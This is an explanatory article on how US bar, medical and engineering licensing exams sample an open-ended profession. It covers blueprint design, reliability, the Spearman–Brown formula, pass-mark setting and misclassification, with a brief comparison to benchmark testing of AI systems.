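# Professional licensing exams as finite tests of open-ended human competence

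## What licensing exams are and what a pass is taken to show

A professional licence is a government's permission to do work that the law forbids to everyone else. In the United States, lawyers need one to appear in court for a client, doctors need one to prescribe drugs, and many engineers need one to sign off the design of a public bridge. Nearly all of them have to pass a written test, called a licensing exam, to get the licence. These exams are short compared with the careers that follow. A new lawyer, for example, spends two days on one and may then practise for forty years.

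The US constitution leaves the professions to the states, so no national licence exists in law, medicine or engineering. Each state has its own statutes and boards, and most use exams written by national bodies. *A Primer on Engineering Licensure in the United States* (Musselman, Nelson and Phillips, 2011) traces the engineering laws to a series of construction failures that killed people in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Wyoming passed the first such law in 1907, and the other states took about forty years to follow.

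The reasoning is much the same in all three professions. Clients and patients usually can't tell good work from bad until it is too late, and some of the people at risk never chose the practitioner (a driver on a bridge did not hire its engineer). So the state checks practitioners before they start work, to assure the public of what Musselman and colleagues call "a minimum level of competence". This is the level of ability at which a board judges a new practitioner safe to work, and a licence doesn't certify anything beyond it. Economists have long complained that licences also keep competitors out and prices up, but that objection is about whether to license at all, not what the exams measure.

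These professions are hard to examine because they are open-ended, meaning that nobody can list in advance the cases that will come up. A lawyer will have to draft contracts for products that did not exist when she sat the exam. A doctor will meet a patient with three illnesses at once who takes a drug approved last year. Every building site has its own soil. Musselman and colleagues give the usual legal definition of engineering as the "creative application of science and mathematics", and the experience rule they describe reflects the same idea by requiring an applicant's four years of work to grow in complexity rather than repeat the first year's work. The practice domain is the whole range of situations in which a licence-holder should be able to act competently, and the test domain is the much narrower range of tasks that could appear on the exam. A forklift driver's test can cover most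 of what the driver will do, but the bar exam can cover far less of a lawyer's work.

### Law

In each US jurisdiction, the highest court controls who may practise before it, with help from a bar admissions agency. The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), a non-profit founded in 1931, supplies bar exam questions to 54 of the 56 jurisdictions, according to NCBE (2026).

Most of them have used the Uniform Bar Examination, or UBE, which takes twelve hours over two days. On the Tuesday, candidates spend three hours writing six essays and another three on two longer writing projects called performance tasks, according to *Uniform Bar Examination*, a guide for SMU's law students. For each performance task, they receive a file of facts and a small library of legal sources and must write the kind of document a junior lawyer would. On the Wednesday, they answer 200 multiple-choice questions.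 The multiple-choice questions count for half the score, the essays for 30% and the performance tasks for 20%, on a 400-point scale, according to *What Is the UBE?*, a page from NCBE's magazine, The Bar Examiner.

NCBE is now replacing this exam with the NextGen UBE, which ten jurisdictions first gave in the last week of July 2026. NCBE's *Ten Jurisdictions Complete the Inaugural Administration of the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026) reports that 2,640 people finished it and that 52 jurisdictions will have begun to use it by July 2028. The old exam runs for the last time in February 2028. NextGen is shorter, with three three-hour sections over a day and a half. According to the legal news site Above the Law (2025), which cites the exam's blueprint (the published plan that sets how much of an exam goes to each subject and skill), each section has 40 stand-alone multiple-choice questions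 for 49% of the score, two integrated question sets for 21% and one performance task for 30%. An integrated set asks several questions about one story. NCBE's *Preparing for the NextGen UBE* gives police reports and deposition excerpts as examples of documents a candidate might have to work from.

NCBE presents the new exam as a shift towards skills, and the shift is real but partial. The exam covers eight areas of law, including contracts, evidence and torts, and seven skills, including client counselling and negotiation. Performance tasks rise from a fifth of the score to nearly a third, but stand-alone multiple-choice questions still count for 49%, compared with 50% for the multiple-choice day of the old exam. Candidates show their counselling skill by typing on a laptop, with no client present. Each candidate gets a single score between 500 and 750. The Bar Examiner (2026) explains that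 there are no separate scores for the sections or question types. A candidate can therefore make up for clumsy drafting with a good memory for rules.

### Medicine

Doctors take the United States Medical Licensing Examination, the USMLE, which the Federation of State Medical Boards runs jointly with NBME, a non-profit testing body. (Graduates of osteopathic medical schools, a parallel branch of American medical training, may take a separate series called COMLEX-USA.) It has three parts, or Steps, and candidates spread them over several years. USMLE's *2027 Bulletin of Information* (2026) gives the details:

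| Part | What it is meant to assess | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Applying basic science to medicine | About 280 multiple-choice questions | One day, about 8 hours |
| Step 2 Clinical Knowledge | Caring for patients under supervision | About 316 multiple-choice questions | One day, about 9 hours |
| Step 3 | Practising without supervision | About 412 multiple-choice questions and 13 or 14 simulated cases | Two days, about 7 and 9 hours |

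The three Steps of the USMLE, the US medical licensing exam, include roughly a thousand multiple-choice questions over four days, far more than lawyers face. The exam also includes simulated cases, in which the candidate manages a patient on a computer for ten or twenty minutes at most, ordering tests and treatments as the illness develops. Candidates must take Step 3 last, and USMLE recommends that they first finish, or nearly finish, at least a year of hospital training. Candidates who fail the same Step four times may not try again. Until 2020, candidates also took a Clinical Skills exam, in which they interviewed and examined actors who played patients. USMLE has since dropped it, and the whole exam is now taken on a computer.

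A doctor who has passed all three Steps and finished the training that the state requires can get a licence, which legally covers all of medicine. A newly licensed doctor who has never trained as a surgeon therefore commits no offence by operating. The main barrier in practice is a separate credential, board certification. After several years of specialist training, a doctor may take a further exam set by a private board for that specialty, such as the American Board of Internal Medicine. The law does not require certification, but many hospitals and insurers will not work with doctors who lack it.

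A licensing exam is compulsory, covers the whole profession and sets a minimum. People confuse it with certification exams, which are optional and specialist, and which doctors take to show that they have gone well beyond the minimum. A finding that certified doctors do better work than uncertified ones is therefore weak support for the licensing exam, because the exams differ and because doctors who choose to take a certification exam differ from those who don't.

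### Engineering

Engineering licences are based on two exams from the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which is made up of the state licensing boards. Students usually take the Fundamentals of Engineering exam (FE) near the end of their degree. According to Missouri S&T, a university whose test centre runs the FE, it comes in seven versions, from chemical to "other disciplines". NCEES intends the later Principles and Practice of Engineering exam (PE) for people with at least four years of work in their own branch of engineering.

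According to NCEES's *Examinee Guide* (2026), the FE has 110 questions and lasts five hours and twenty minutes. Most PE exams have 80 or 85 questions and take eight hours or a little more. The structural exam has four parts and takes 23 hours, which fits the harm that a badly designed tall building can do. Candidates work at a computer with a searchable handbook, so they don't need to memorize formulas. Most questions are multiple choice; in others, candidates type a number or click on part of a drawing. NCEES marks every answer right or wrong and gives no credit for a sound method with a slip at the end. Candidates learn only whether they passed, plus a breakdown by topic if they failed.

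Many candidates fail the PE exam, though most hold engineering degrees and they have worked for years under a licensed engineer. In the first half of 2026, 62% of first-time candidates and 43% of repeat candidates passed the structural version of the civil exam. Pass rates alone can't show whether the exam catches weaknesses that the degree and the supervisor missed or measures something the job doesn't require.

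Licensing is least strictly compulsory in engineering, where many states let engineers at manufacturers and utilities work without a licence. In 2011, Musselman and colleagues counted only fourteen states without such an exemption.

### Other countries

Other countries license professionals differently from the United States. Since 2021, would-be solicitors in England and Wales have taken the Solicitors Qualifying Examination, which has a long multiple-choice stage followed by a skills stage where candidates interview a client and argue a case aloud in front of an assessor. They also need two years of legal work experience. Canada has its own medical exam, the Medical Council of Canada Qualifying Examination, which some American boards have accepted for licensing doctors. The sharpest contrast is in Canadian engineering. Engineers with a degree from an accredited Canadian programme generally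 take an exam on law and ethics but no technical exam like the American FE or PE. For technical competence, regulators rely on the degree and supervised experience.

### From the work to the licence and back

Someone who relies on a new lawyer because she passed the bar exam assumes that the questions represent the work of the profession, that her score reflects the quality of her answers, that the score justifies a licence, and that the licence indicates how well she will work later. Any one of these assumptions can be wrong even if the others are right.

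Exam developers first have to decide which part of the practice domain to test, usually by asking practitioners. Gundersen (2026), NCBE's president, writes in *The Bar Exam Enters a New Era* that nearly 15,000 lawyers answered the survey behind the NextGen exam. NCEES's *2026 Fundamentals of Engineering* (2026) describes a similar survey about what new graduates need to know to keep the public safe. This selection goes wrong if the exam omits something that matters, or if what matters can't be tested in a written exam.

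To score an exam, NCEES counts the correct answers and converts the total to a scale that allows for small differences in difficulty between versions. Written answers need human judgement, so on the NextGen exam each jurisdiction's graders mark them twice and then reconcile the marks. Scores also depend partly on luck, since the same person might have scored higher or lower with other questions on another day. Testing specialists measure this effect as reliability, a number from 0 to 1 that describes how consistent scores would be if candidates sat a different but equivalent form of the exam.

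The pass mark, or cut score, is the score at or above which a candidate counts as minimally competent. NCEES has subject experts set its pass marks and does not publish them. For the bar exam, each jurisdiction picks its own. Under the rules in The Bar Examiner, a state must accept a transferred UBE score that meets its own pass mark, even if that score was a fail in the state where the candidate sat the exam. The same answers can therefore pass in one state and fail in another, because each state decides how much knowledge is enough. Besides the exam, licensing boards require a degree and, depending on the profession, supervised experience or an inquiry into the applicant's character.

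The last inference, and the one the public cares about, is that people with licences will do competent work. Alex Mechaber, who runs the USMLE at NBME, said in USMLE's *New Study* (2023) that the exam is meant to ensure that licensed doctors have the knowledge and skills for safe and effective care. He speaks for the exam's owner, but researchers can check how doctors perform, at least in principle, by following them into practice and comparing their scores with what happens to their patients. How well scores predict these outcomes is called their predictive validity.

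The same four steps come up in testing AI. Researchers and companies judge AI systems largely by fixed sets of questions, and some critics hold that no such set can measure an ability that covers an open-ended set of tasks. Yet law, medicine and engineering have admitted people to open-ended work partly on the basis of fixed tests for about a century. If a two-day exam can certify a lawyer, can a fixed test certify an AI system, and does it matter that AI systems now pass the bar exam? One could take their passes at face value, as courts do with human candidates. Or one could suspect that the exam works for people only because of other facts about them: they have been through law school, they learned the rules in roughly the way other lawyers do, and someone who can answer 200 questions about contracts and torts can usually also hold a conversation with a client. Choosing between these readings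 requires knowing how well the exams work for people, and why.

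## How a profession is turned into a finite set of questions

Nobody has a list of everything a lawyer or a doctor will face, so exam developers start with a practice analysis, a survey of what new members of the profession do at work. They use the results to choose what to test and how much it should count. Then they write questions, try them on volunteers and put the ones that work into an exam. Each stage leaves out some of what the profession does. The bar exam is a well-documented example, because NCBE published reports throughout its design of the NextGen exam, from the first consultations in 2018 to the last trial in January 2026.

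### From the survey to the blueprint

NCBE ran its survey from August to October 2019. According to NCBE's *Phase 2 Report of the Testing Task Force*, it covered 179 tasks (such as working out the best court in which to start a case), 77 areas of legal knowledge, and 36 skills and personal traits. New lawyers (those licensed for three years or less) rated how often they did each task and how much it mattered. Lawyers who had worked with or supervised new lawyers rated the same items for those new lawyers. Because the full list would have tired respondents, each got one of four parts at random.

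The survey's 14,846 usable respondents were volunteers, not a random sample. The United States has no central register of lawyers to sample from, so NCBE invited everyone eligible. About 31,000 people opened the survey, and more than 11,000 of them answered nothing after the screening question. Only 21% of the respondents were new lawyers. The sampling probably did little harm to the ranking of tasks, since new and senior lawyers gave very similar ratings and the mix of states roughly matched the profession's. A bigger limit is that a survey like this records what new lawyers do, so it misses what they ought to do but don't, as well as mistakes that neither they nor their supervisors noticed.

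NCBE's *Phase 3 Report of the Testing Task Force* (2020) describes how a committee of 17 practising lawyers then cut the list down over three days of online meetings. The committee considered only the 136 tasks that about half or more of the respondents had rated as frequent or moderately frequent. It merged nine of these into others and removed 24, mostly because the work, such as preparing the record of a case for an appeal, was beyond a new lawyer. The remaining 103 tasks fell under seven skills.

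Cutting off at half is common in practice analyses, but it has an odd effect on an exam that is meant to protect the public. A rare task drops out however much harm a mistake in it would do. Setting up and running an account to hold clients' money, for example, was among the tasks that new lawyers were least likely to do. Yet a new lawyer's licence lets her open such an account, and handle the appeal too. (A separate ethics exam covers some of the rules on clients' money.)

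The committee also had to say how much each skill should count. It could have given all seven the same weight, or weighted them by the number of tasks under each, but the members chose to use their own judgement:

| Skill | Tasks on the final list | Recommended weight |
|---|---|---|
| Legal research | 5 | 17.5% |
| Issue spotting and evaluation | 7 | 17.5% |
| Investigation and analysis | 17 | 17.5% |
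| Legal writing and drafting | 24 | 14.5% |
| Client counselling and advising | 14 | 11.9% |
| Negotiation and dispute resolution | 23 | 11.9% |
| Client relationship and management | 13 | 9.2% |

Negotiation has more than a fifth of the tasks but about an eighth of the weight. That isn't necessarily wrong, because the number of tasks depends on how finely the survey's writers divided the work, and research tasks were among those that lawyers reported most often. But the weights are the opinion of 17 people who had read the data, and another 17 might well have chosen different weights.

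The 77 knowledge areas shrank in the same way, to 25 and then to 11. NCBE then moved three of the 11 (ethics, research methods and dispute resolution) into the skills questions, which left the eight subjects on the exam. Family law will become a ninth subject from July 2028, according to NCBE's *NextGen UBE Blueprint* (2025). Until then it appears only in questions that supply the relevant law, so candidates don't need to have studied it.

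NCBE limits the exam to so few subjects because a new lawyer gets a general licence. Its *Final Report of the Testing Task Force* concludes that the exam should therefore test only what is fundamental to many kinds of practice. As a result, the exam covers much less than the licence does.

Engineers have gone the other way and split their exams. *The Ultimate Test* (Boykin, 2016) reports that there was one PE exam for all mechanical engineers in 1995 and three by 2016. A narrower exam can cover more of its own field. NCEES also rewrites the specification for each PE exam every six to eight years, which takes 12 to 18 months. Licensed engineers rate tasks and knowledge areas, and a committee turns the top-rated ones into the new specification. NCEES wants at least 200 respondents for each survey, far fewer than NCBE had, but they all work in one branch of engineering. The bar exam lags behind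 the profession by about as long, since the questions that candidates answered in July 2026 reflect what lawyers said about their work in 2019.

In medicine, the blueprint sorts the same questions in several ways. USMLE's *Step 2 CK Score Report* gives the share of questions by what the doctor has to do (diagnosis is 40–50% of the exam), by body system and by specialty. In the body-system breakdown, pregnancy and childbirth make up 3–7% of the questions, or roughly 10 to 22 on an exam of about 316.

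### Writing the questions and trying them out

To keep one version of the exam equivalent to the next, NCBE has its writers work from templates. Each template fixes the skill, the area of law, the answer format, the marking scheme and whether the candidate gets legal sources, as NCBE's *The NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026) explains. The writer supplies new facts. On a stand-alone question, the candidate chooses one answer out of four or two out of six. Each question set is built around either drafting a document or advising a client.

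Each trial resembled the real exam more closely than the one before. Gundersen describes four pilot rounds in 2022 and 2023 with more than 2,500 law students and recent graduates, and a field test in January 2024 with 4,016 people at 88 law schools. In October 2024 more than 2,000 people who had just taken the real bar exam sat a complete nine-hour version. Another 1,512 began the final trial in January 2026, and 1,500 finished it.

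Question writers use trials like these to check two statistics for each question. The first is its difficulty, the share of people who get it right. In the final trial, the single-answer questions averaged 60%, ranging from 21% to 88%. A question that everyone gets right takes up time without distinguishing between test-takers. The second statistic is the correlation between getting the question right and doing well on the whole exam, which averaged 0.24 for the same questions. A correlation that low is normal for a single question, and a hundred such questions can together make a good exam.

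NCBE sends a question back for review when its correlation is too low, because a low figure often means that the question is ambiguous or has the wrong answer marked as correct. But a question would also show a low correlation if it tested a valuable ability unrelated to knowing the law, such as sensing when a client is holding something back, because candidates with that ability would be scattered throughout the rankings. Reviewers can keep such a question if they see its point, but its low correlation makes it look faulty.

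NCBE's analysis found one dominant factor in candidates' answers, meaning a single underlying difference between candidates that accounts for much more of the pattern than any other. NCBE takes this as support for reporting a single score. The factor may appear because law graduates who know more law are also better at advising clients, or because the advising questions mostly test knowledge of law in a different format. Statistical analysis of the answers can't distinguish between these explanations. That would require measuring how well the same people advise real clients.

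NCBE also looked for questions that are harder for one group than for another group of equal overall ability. It found very few in the final trial, but it could compare only men and women because the other groups were too small.

The live exam also includes trial questions. Of the 120 stand-alone questions each candidate answers, 20 are on trial and don't count, and neither does one of the six question sets. Candidates can't tell which ones are unscored. Their scores therefore come from 100 stand-alone questions, five question sets and three performance tasks. With the subjects evenly spread, about a dozen of the 100 scored stand-alone questions will be on torts, the law of wrongful injury, which fills several shelves of a law library.

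### What the questions leave out

The test domain is smaller than the practice domain because the committees cut subjects and because of the exam's format. NCBE defines what the exam measures as the ability to apply legal principles through lawyering skills "under standardized, time-bound conditions". Legal work has deadlines but is not standardized, so an exam can fit this definition perfectly and still differ from legal practice.

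The exam lists negotiation and client counselling among its skills but includes no live conversation. The committee describes negotiation as involving speaking, listening and expressing disagreement, and client counselling as involving speaking, listening and cultural competence. Candidates show these skills by choosing options and typing answers. A candidate can explain which settlement offer her client should accept, but she never has to respond to an opponent who gets angry, bluffs or changes position. A second committee, of 28 law teachers, judges and bar officials, advised on the exam's design. According to NCBE, some of its members strongly doubted that negotiation, counselling and client management could be tested objectively and without bias, but NCBE kept all three.

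NCBE could have used simulations with actors. People it consulted said that simulations would be more realistic but would also cost more, make marking more subjective and allow bias. Medical licensing used actors in the USMLE's Clinical Skills exam until USMLE dropped it. That was the only part of the USMLE in which candidates had to get the story out of a patient. In a written question on diagnosis, the author has already decided which of the patient's remarks matter and put them in a paragraph.

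Noticing that a problem exists is even harder to test on paper. Issue spotting is one of the seven skills, and NCBE tests a version of it. On some topics, candidates get no legal sources and have to recognize from the facts that the topic is relevant. But they know there is something to find, because the question writer included every fact on purpose. A lawyer in an office gets no such signal. A client who wants a simple will may mention that her brother has been running her business, and the lawyer has to notice that this could matter and ask about it.

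Licensing exams also leave out work that takes months. The longest task on the bar exam takes about an hour, so candidates don't find out whether a client followed their advice or have to change their plan when a witness backs out, as practicing lawyers do. The USMLE's simulated cases partly capture such work, because the patient's illness develops, but the candidate never has to remember to call the patient back.

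Finding the law is the omission that has drawn the most direct criticism. Candidates get a small library with each performance task. The legal news site Above the Law objected to this plan in *'New And Improved Bar Exam' Promises To Be Neither New Nor Improved* (2021), arguing that the real skill lies in finding the relevant cases and seeing that they matter, and that candidates should be free to search everything. NCBE's survey partly supports this, since three of the most commonly performed tasks were kinds of research. The exam does have a research version of the performance task, with questions about the sources before the writing begins, but someone else has picked the sources. NCBE says it supplies them because it wants to measure reasoning about the law, not skill in navigating documents. An open search would also use a lot of exam time, the scarcest resource, on a single problem.

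Lawyers in the survey rated integrity among the most critical traits, but NCBE decided that it was hard to teach and even harder to test reliably. Licensing boards look into it separately through inquiries into applicants' character.

If people who know the law well also tend to notice problems and negotiate well, the exam can still pick out many of the right people without testing those skills. Checking whether they do requires evidence about lawyers, which the blueprint doesn't provide.

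### How many questions are enough

Even if every question came from the right domain, an exam would still be a tiny sample of it. The luck of which questions come up evens out as their number grows, so reliability rises. The Spearman–Brown formula, which the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, gives the reliability of an exam from the reliability of one of its questions:

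r_k = k·r₁ / (1 + (k−1)·r₁)

Here k is the number of questions and r₁ is the reliability of a single question, meaning the correlation between people's scores on two questions of the same kind. If r₁ is 0.05 for a multiple-choice question, knowing that someone got one question right tells you almost nothing about whether they will get the next one right. But 200 such questions together have a reliability of 200 × 0.05 / (1 + 199 × 0.05), or about 0.91.

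A single essay is much more reliable. Suppose r₁ is 0.25 for an essay, five times as high. Six essays then have a reliability of 6 × 0.25 / (1 + 5 × 0.25) = 1.5 / 2.25, or only 0.67. Reaching 0.90 would take 27 essays, or thirteen and a half hours of writing at half an hour each.

These values of r₁ are illustrative, but the one for multiple choice is realistic. Squaring the correlation between a question and the whole exam gives a rough estimate of the correlation between two questions. Questions in the trial of the NextGen exam had an average correlation of 0.24 with the whole exam, which gives about 0.06.

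The formula follows from a simple idea about where differences in scores come from, which testing specialists have developed into generalizability theory. Imagine that each candidate could answer every possible question of a given kind. Some candidates would have higher averages than others, and the variance of those averages is the variance between people, σ²_p. Each candidate would also do better on some cases than her average and worse on others, in a way that differs from candidate to candidate. The size of this variation is the variance between cases, σ²_pc. (The differences that come from some cases being harder for everyone don't count here, because they don't change the order of candidates who sit the same exam.) When an exam averages over n cases, the luck of the draw shrinks to σ²_pc / n, and the differences between people stay as they are. Reliability is the share of the variance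 in scores that comes from differences between people:

reliability = σ²_p / (σ²_p + σ²_pc / n)

With one case, this equals r₁, and writing the formula for n cases in terms of r₁ gives the Spearman–Brown formula. For the essays above, a single-essay reliability of 0.25 means that the variance between cases is three times the variance between people, so six essays have a reliability of 1 / (1 + 3/6), or 0.67 again.

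Professional ability takes many cases to measure because σ²_pc in this formula is large. A doctor who handles a patient with chest pain superbly may do badly with the next patient, who has a thyroid disease. Medical educators call this case specificity. Because of it, a single case, however long and realistic, mostly shows how a person does on that case. If ability were general, so that a good lawyer was good at nearly every problem, σ²_pc would be small and two or three cases would be enough.

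The formula includes the number of cases on the exam but not the number in the domain. An opinion poll works the same way, since a thousand people are about as good a sample of a large country as of a small one. A couple of hundred questions can therefore measure competence in an endless domain, as long as they are a fair sample of it. But exam writers sample from the test domain, not from the work itself. Adding questions brings a candidate's score closer to her true average on exam-type questions, but it does not correct for the difference between those questions and the work.

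### Many short questions or a few long tasks

Exam time is limited, so the important measure is how much reliability each hour of testing provides. The table below applies the Spearman–Brown formula to the same assumed values for multiple-choice questions and essays, and to an assumed value of 0.30 for an hour-long performance task. It allows 1.8 minutes for each multiple-choice question, the time NCBE expects, and half an hour for each essay.

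| Hours of testing | Multiple choice | Essays | Performance tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 6 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Hours needed for 0.90 | about 5 | 13.5 | 21 |

Tasks that closely resemble the job take longer, so fewer of them fit into an exam. In law, six hours of multiple choice cover 200 situations and give a dependable score, but lawyers never answer multiple-choice questions at work. Six hours of performance tasks are much closer to what a junior lawyer does, but they cover only six situations, and a candidate's result depends heavily on which six she gets.

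Better marking can improve reliability less than setting more essays does. If a third of the variance between cases in the essay example really comes from differences between graders, having two graders mark each of the six essays raises the reliability from 0.67 to 0.71, and perfect graders would raise it only to 0.75. Setting twelve essays with one grader each raises it to 0.80. The graders read the same number of answers as when two people mark six essays, but the candidates have to write for twice as long.

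Graders still disagree. In the final NextGen trial, 140 graders marked more than 64,000 written answers, and each answer was marked twice. The two marks were close enough to need no further discussion for 97% of the drafting answers, 78% of the counselling answers and 77% of the performance tasks. NCBE calls these results strong and consistent with the earlier trial, but agreement on performance tasks had fallen from 95%, a large drop for a part of the exam that carries 30% of the score. NCBE reports that teams of graders that met often to compare their marking disagreed less. It also caught one grader who had been using the wrong criteria and agreed with the other graders only about half the time on four questions. This might have gone unnoticed if each answer had been marked only once.

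The NextGen exam is a compromise between the formats. Of its nine hours, NCBE expects candidates to need about 216 minutes (40%) for the stand-alone multiple-choice questions, which make up 49% of the score. The question sets take 144 minutes for 21%, and the performance tasks take three hours for 30%. Giving the stand-alone questions more of the score than of the time helps reliability. NCBE says it includes them for breadth and to keep scores comparable from one exam to the next, and includes the performance tasks for depth. Supplying the law with each performance task probably helps reliability too, since candidates who happen to have studied the topic get less of an advantage.

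This also explains why NCBE reports one combined score, which is steadier, although the committee on design generally favoured a minimum score on each part so that nobody could pass on knowledge alone. A separate pass or fail on three hours of performance tasks would rest on three cases. At the assumed 0.56, it would fail a good many competent people who happened to get three cases that didn't suit them.

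NCBE estimated the whole exam's reliability at 0.90 in the October 2024 trial and 0.87 in the January 2026 one, a little below the level it describes as strong (above 0.90). Reliability compares the error in scores with the differences between candidates, and much of the fall occurred because the second group's scores were less spread out. With the first group's spread, the same amount of error would have given 0.89. Both figures are based on how consistently people answered within one sitting, so they leave out day-to-day changes such as the effect of a bad night's sleep. Scores from the live exam will be a better test, because the volunteers had nothing at stake and finished the performance tasks in a median of 37 minutes, when NCBE expects an hour.

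Another way to express reliability is the standard error of measurement, the typical distance between a person's score and the average she would get over many equivalent exams. In the January 2026 trial it was 11.5 points on a scale of 500 to 750. A related figure for the USMLE's Step 2 is the typical change in score if the same person took it again with different questions, which is 8 points. Scores of recent candidates from American and Canadian medical schools have a standard deviation of 15, so an 8-point change implies a reliability of about 0.85.

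On these figures, the medical exam is no more reliable than the bar exam, but the error matters less because the average candidate in that group scores 250 and the pass mark is 218. Few of them score close enough to the pass mark for 8 points to change the result. People who take the bar exam are more often near the pass mark. The average score in the January trial was 617.5, and NCBE recommends that states set their pass marks between 610 and 620, a range narrower than the standard error.

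## What a pass claims and how the claim can be checked

A reliable exam gives a candidate much the same score whichever version she takes, but a licensing board still has to decide what score is enough to pass, because there is no natural break between the scores of competent and incompetent people. Boards usually ask a panel of practitioners to recommend a passing score and then make their own decision.

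### How a panel arrives at a pass mark

The most familiar method of setting a pass mark comes from a 1971 handbook chapter by William Angoff. Panelists agree on a description of a candidate who is only just competent. For each question on the exam, each panelist estimates what share of such candidates would answer correctly. If three panelists say 50%, 60% and 70% for a question about hearsay evidence, the average is 60%, so a barely competent candidate can expect to earn 0.6 of a mark on it. The pass mark is the sum of these averages across all the questions. If the averages on a 100-question exam add up to 62, a candidate needs 62 correct answers. In the modified version that most panels now use, the panelists discuss their estimates and then rate every question again.

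In May 2025, NCBE had 84 practising lawyers, judges, law teachers and bar officials describe a barely competent new lawyer for the NextGen exam, as The Bar Examiner reports. They agreed that she knows the core legal concepts, spots significant issues, can do basic research and writes at a functional level. She may still need guidance with complex analysis, nuanced communication and professional judgement. But the licence doesn't require anyone to guide her, and she can open her own office within a week of getting it.

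For the written answers, each panelist read real answers from the October 2024 trial without seeing the marks and picked two that looked just good enough. If trained graders had given those two a 3 and a 4, the standard for that question fell between 3 and 4. On the last day the panelists used a method named after the Dutch psychologist Willem Hofstee, in which they say what pass marks and failure rates they would consider reasonable. This helps prevent a panel from setting a standard that sounds sensible but would fail, say, half the country's law graduates.

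The three methods gave very similar results, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the same 84 people used the same description of a barely competent lawyer each time. If they expected too much of beginners, all three results would be too high. More than two-thirds had held a licence for at least 16 years, though over 80% had recently worked with new lawyers. An error of five percentage points in the same direction on every question would move the pass mark on a 100-question exam by five questions. Nobody can check the estimates by testing a group of barely competent lawyers, because the profession has no independent way to identify such a group.

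### Where policy comes in

NCBE combined the panel's judgement with a statistical comparison of the old and new exams and a projection of how many people would pass at different marks. Its *Guidance Brief on the Recommended NextGen UBE Passing Score Range* (2025) matches the recommended marks of 610 to 620 one for one with marks of 260 to 270 on the old exam.

States giving the old exam already had passing marks from 260 to 270, so the new range reproduces their earlier standards. The panel may have reached the same range by coincidence, but the brief doesn't give the panel's own mark, so readers can't tell how much the wish for continuity shaped the result. NCBE had a practical reason to want continuity, because more than forty jurisdictions accept one another's scores. In a 2026 law-review article, Foster, a director of academic achievement, argues that the plan builds the new exam on a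 flawed foundation. He objects to using recent graduates' performance as the baseline and would prefer a standard based on explicit criteria.

The differences in passing scores among states have little to do with what new lawyers need to know. NCBE's *Bar Exam Pass Rates by Jurisdiction* (2026) lists 35 jurisdictions that gave the old UBE in July 2026. Seventeen required a score of 270, eight required 266, eight required 260, Indiana required 264 and Michigan required 268. A candidate who scored 268 would have passed in New York and failed in Pennsylvania, yet there is no obvious reason why a new lawyer in Pennsylvania needs to know more law than one in New York.

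States also change their passing scores. Iowa lowered its score from 266 to 260 between February and July 2026. Washington made the same cut and, according to FindLaw, applied it to everyone who had taken the exam since 2020. Someone who failed there with a 262 in 2021 therefore qualified a few years later without retaking the exam.

The ten jurisdictions that gave the first NextGen exam chose pass marks from 610 to 616, in the lower part of NCBE's range. NCBE's first results cover 2,630 scores, with a mean of 640.6 and a pass rate of 72.7%. The mean is roughly 25 points above the states' pass marks and 23 points above the mean in the January trial, where the volunteers had nothing at stake. Real candidates' scores therefore probably cluster less tightly around the pass mark than the trial suggested. The table compares the six states' results with those from the previous summer, when they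 all gave the old exam.

| State | Old-exam mark, July 2025 | NextGen mark, July 2026 (old-exam equivalent) | Pass rate, July 2025 | Pass rate, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | 266 | 616 (266) | 58% | 63% |
| Idaho | 270 | 616 (266) | 81% | 80% |
| Maryland | 266 | 616 (266) | 63% | 69% |
| Missouri | 260 | 610 (260) | 79% | 77% |
| Oregon | 270 | 615 (265) | 75% | 80% |
| Washington | 266 | 610 (260) | 72% | 74% |

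Washington's figure is hard to interpret because a fault at the venue stopped 647 people from starting in July and the state had to hold a make-up exam in September (NCBE, 2026). Connecticut, Maryland and Missouri are the useful cases because their new pass marks are the official equivalents of their old ones. The pass rate rose by five percentage points in Connecticut and six in Maryland, and fell by two in Missouri. The pass rate fell in 28 of the 33 jurisdictions that gave the old exam in both summers and have reported results.

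The new marks may therefore be slightly easier to reach than the ones they replaced. NCBE matched the two scales using people who took the real bar exam in July 2024 and the NextGen trial that October, when they had forgotten some law and had no licence at stake. If that lowered their NextGen scores, scoring 616 required more ability in the trial than it does in a live exam. But two states are weak evidence, and pass rates in a single state often move by several points from year to year.

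### Passing and failing by mistake

Wherever a state puts the mark, luck will place some people on the wrong side of it. Testing specialists call a candidate's average over endless repetitions of the exam her true score, as Kane (2012) explains. (Michael Kane was NCBE's director of research for eight years.) The standard error, the typical gap between that and her score on the day, depends on the spread of scores and the exam's reliability:

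standard error = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

With a standard deviation of 25 points and a reliability of 0.90, the standard error is 25 × √0.10, or 7.9 points. A candidate whose true level is 5 points above the pass mark fails if measurement error lowers her score by more than 5 points, or 0.63 standard errors. If errors follow a bell curve, this happens about 26% of the time. A candidate whose true level is 5 points below the mark has the same chance of passing. With the 11.5-point standard error from the January trial of the NextGen exam, both chances would be about 33%.

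Retakes change the balance between these mistakes. The table assumes a standard error of 7.9, three attempts with independent random errors, and no change in what the candidate knows.

| True level's distance from the mark | Wrong result in one attempt | Below the mark: passes at least once in three | Above the mark: fails all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 26% | 60% | 2% |
| 10 points | 10% | 28% | 0.1% |
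| 15 points | 3% | 8% | Under 0.1% |

An exam that allows several attempts rarely excludes a competent person permanently, but it passes many people who are slightly below the standard. Most people study between attempts, so some of those who pass on the third try have reached the standard by then.

Separate pass marks for each part of an exam would tend to make the whole exam harder to pass. A candidate with a 90% chance of passing each of three parts has only a 73% chance of passing all three, if her results on the parts are independent. This is one reason Kane (2009), like NCBE, favours a single combined score.

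When an incompetent candidate passes, her clients suffer, and the state seldom learns of the mistake because licensed lawyers don't retake the exam. A competent candidate who fails loses months of income and perhaps a job offer, and the public loses a lawyer it could have used. The harm from a mistaken failure is easier to see and reverse than the harm from a mistaken pass, which is a reason to tolerate more mistaken failures, up to a limit.

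A board that worries mainly about licensing bad lawyers can set the passing score above the level it considers competent. Raising the score by 8 points, about one standard error, cuts the chance of passing from 26% to 5% for someone 5 points below that level. But it also raises the chance of failing from 26% to 65% for someone 5 points above that level.

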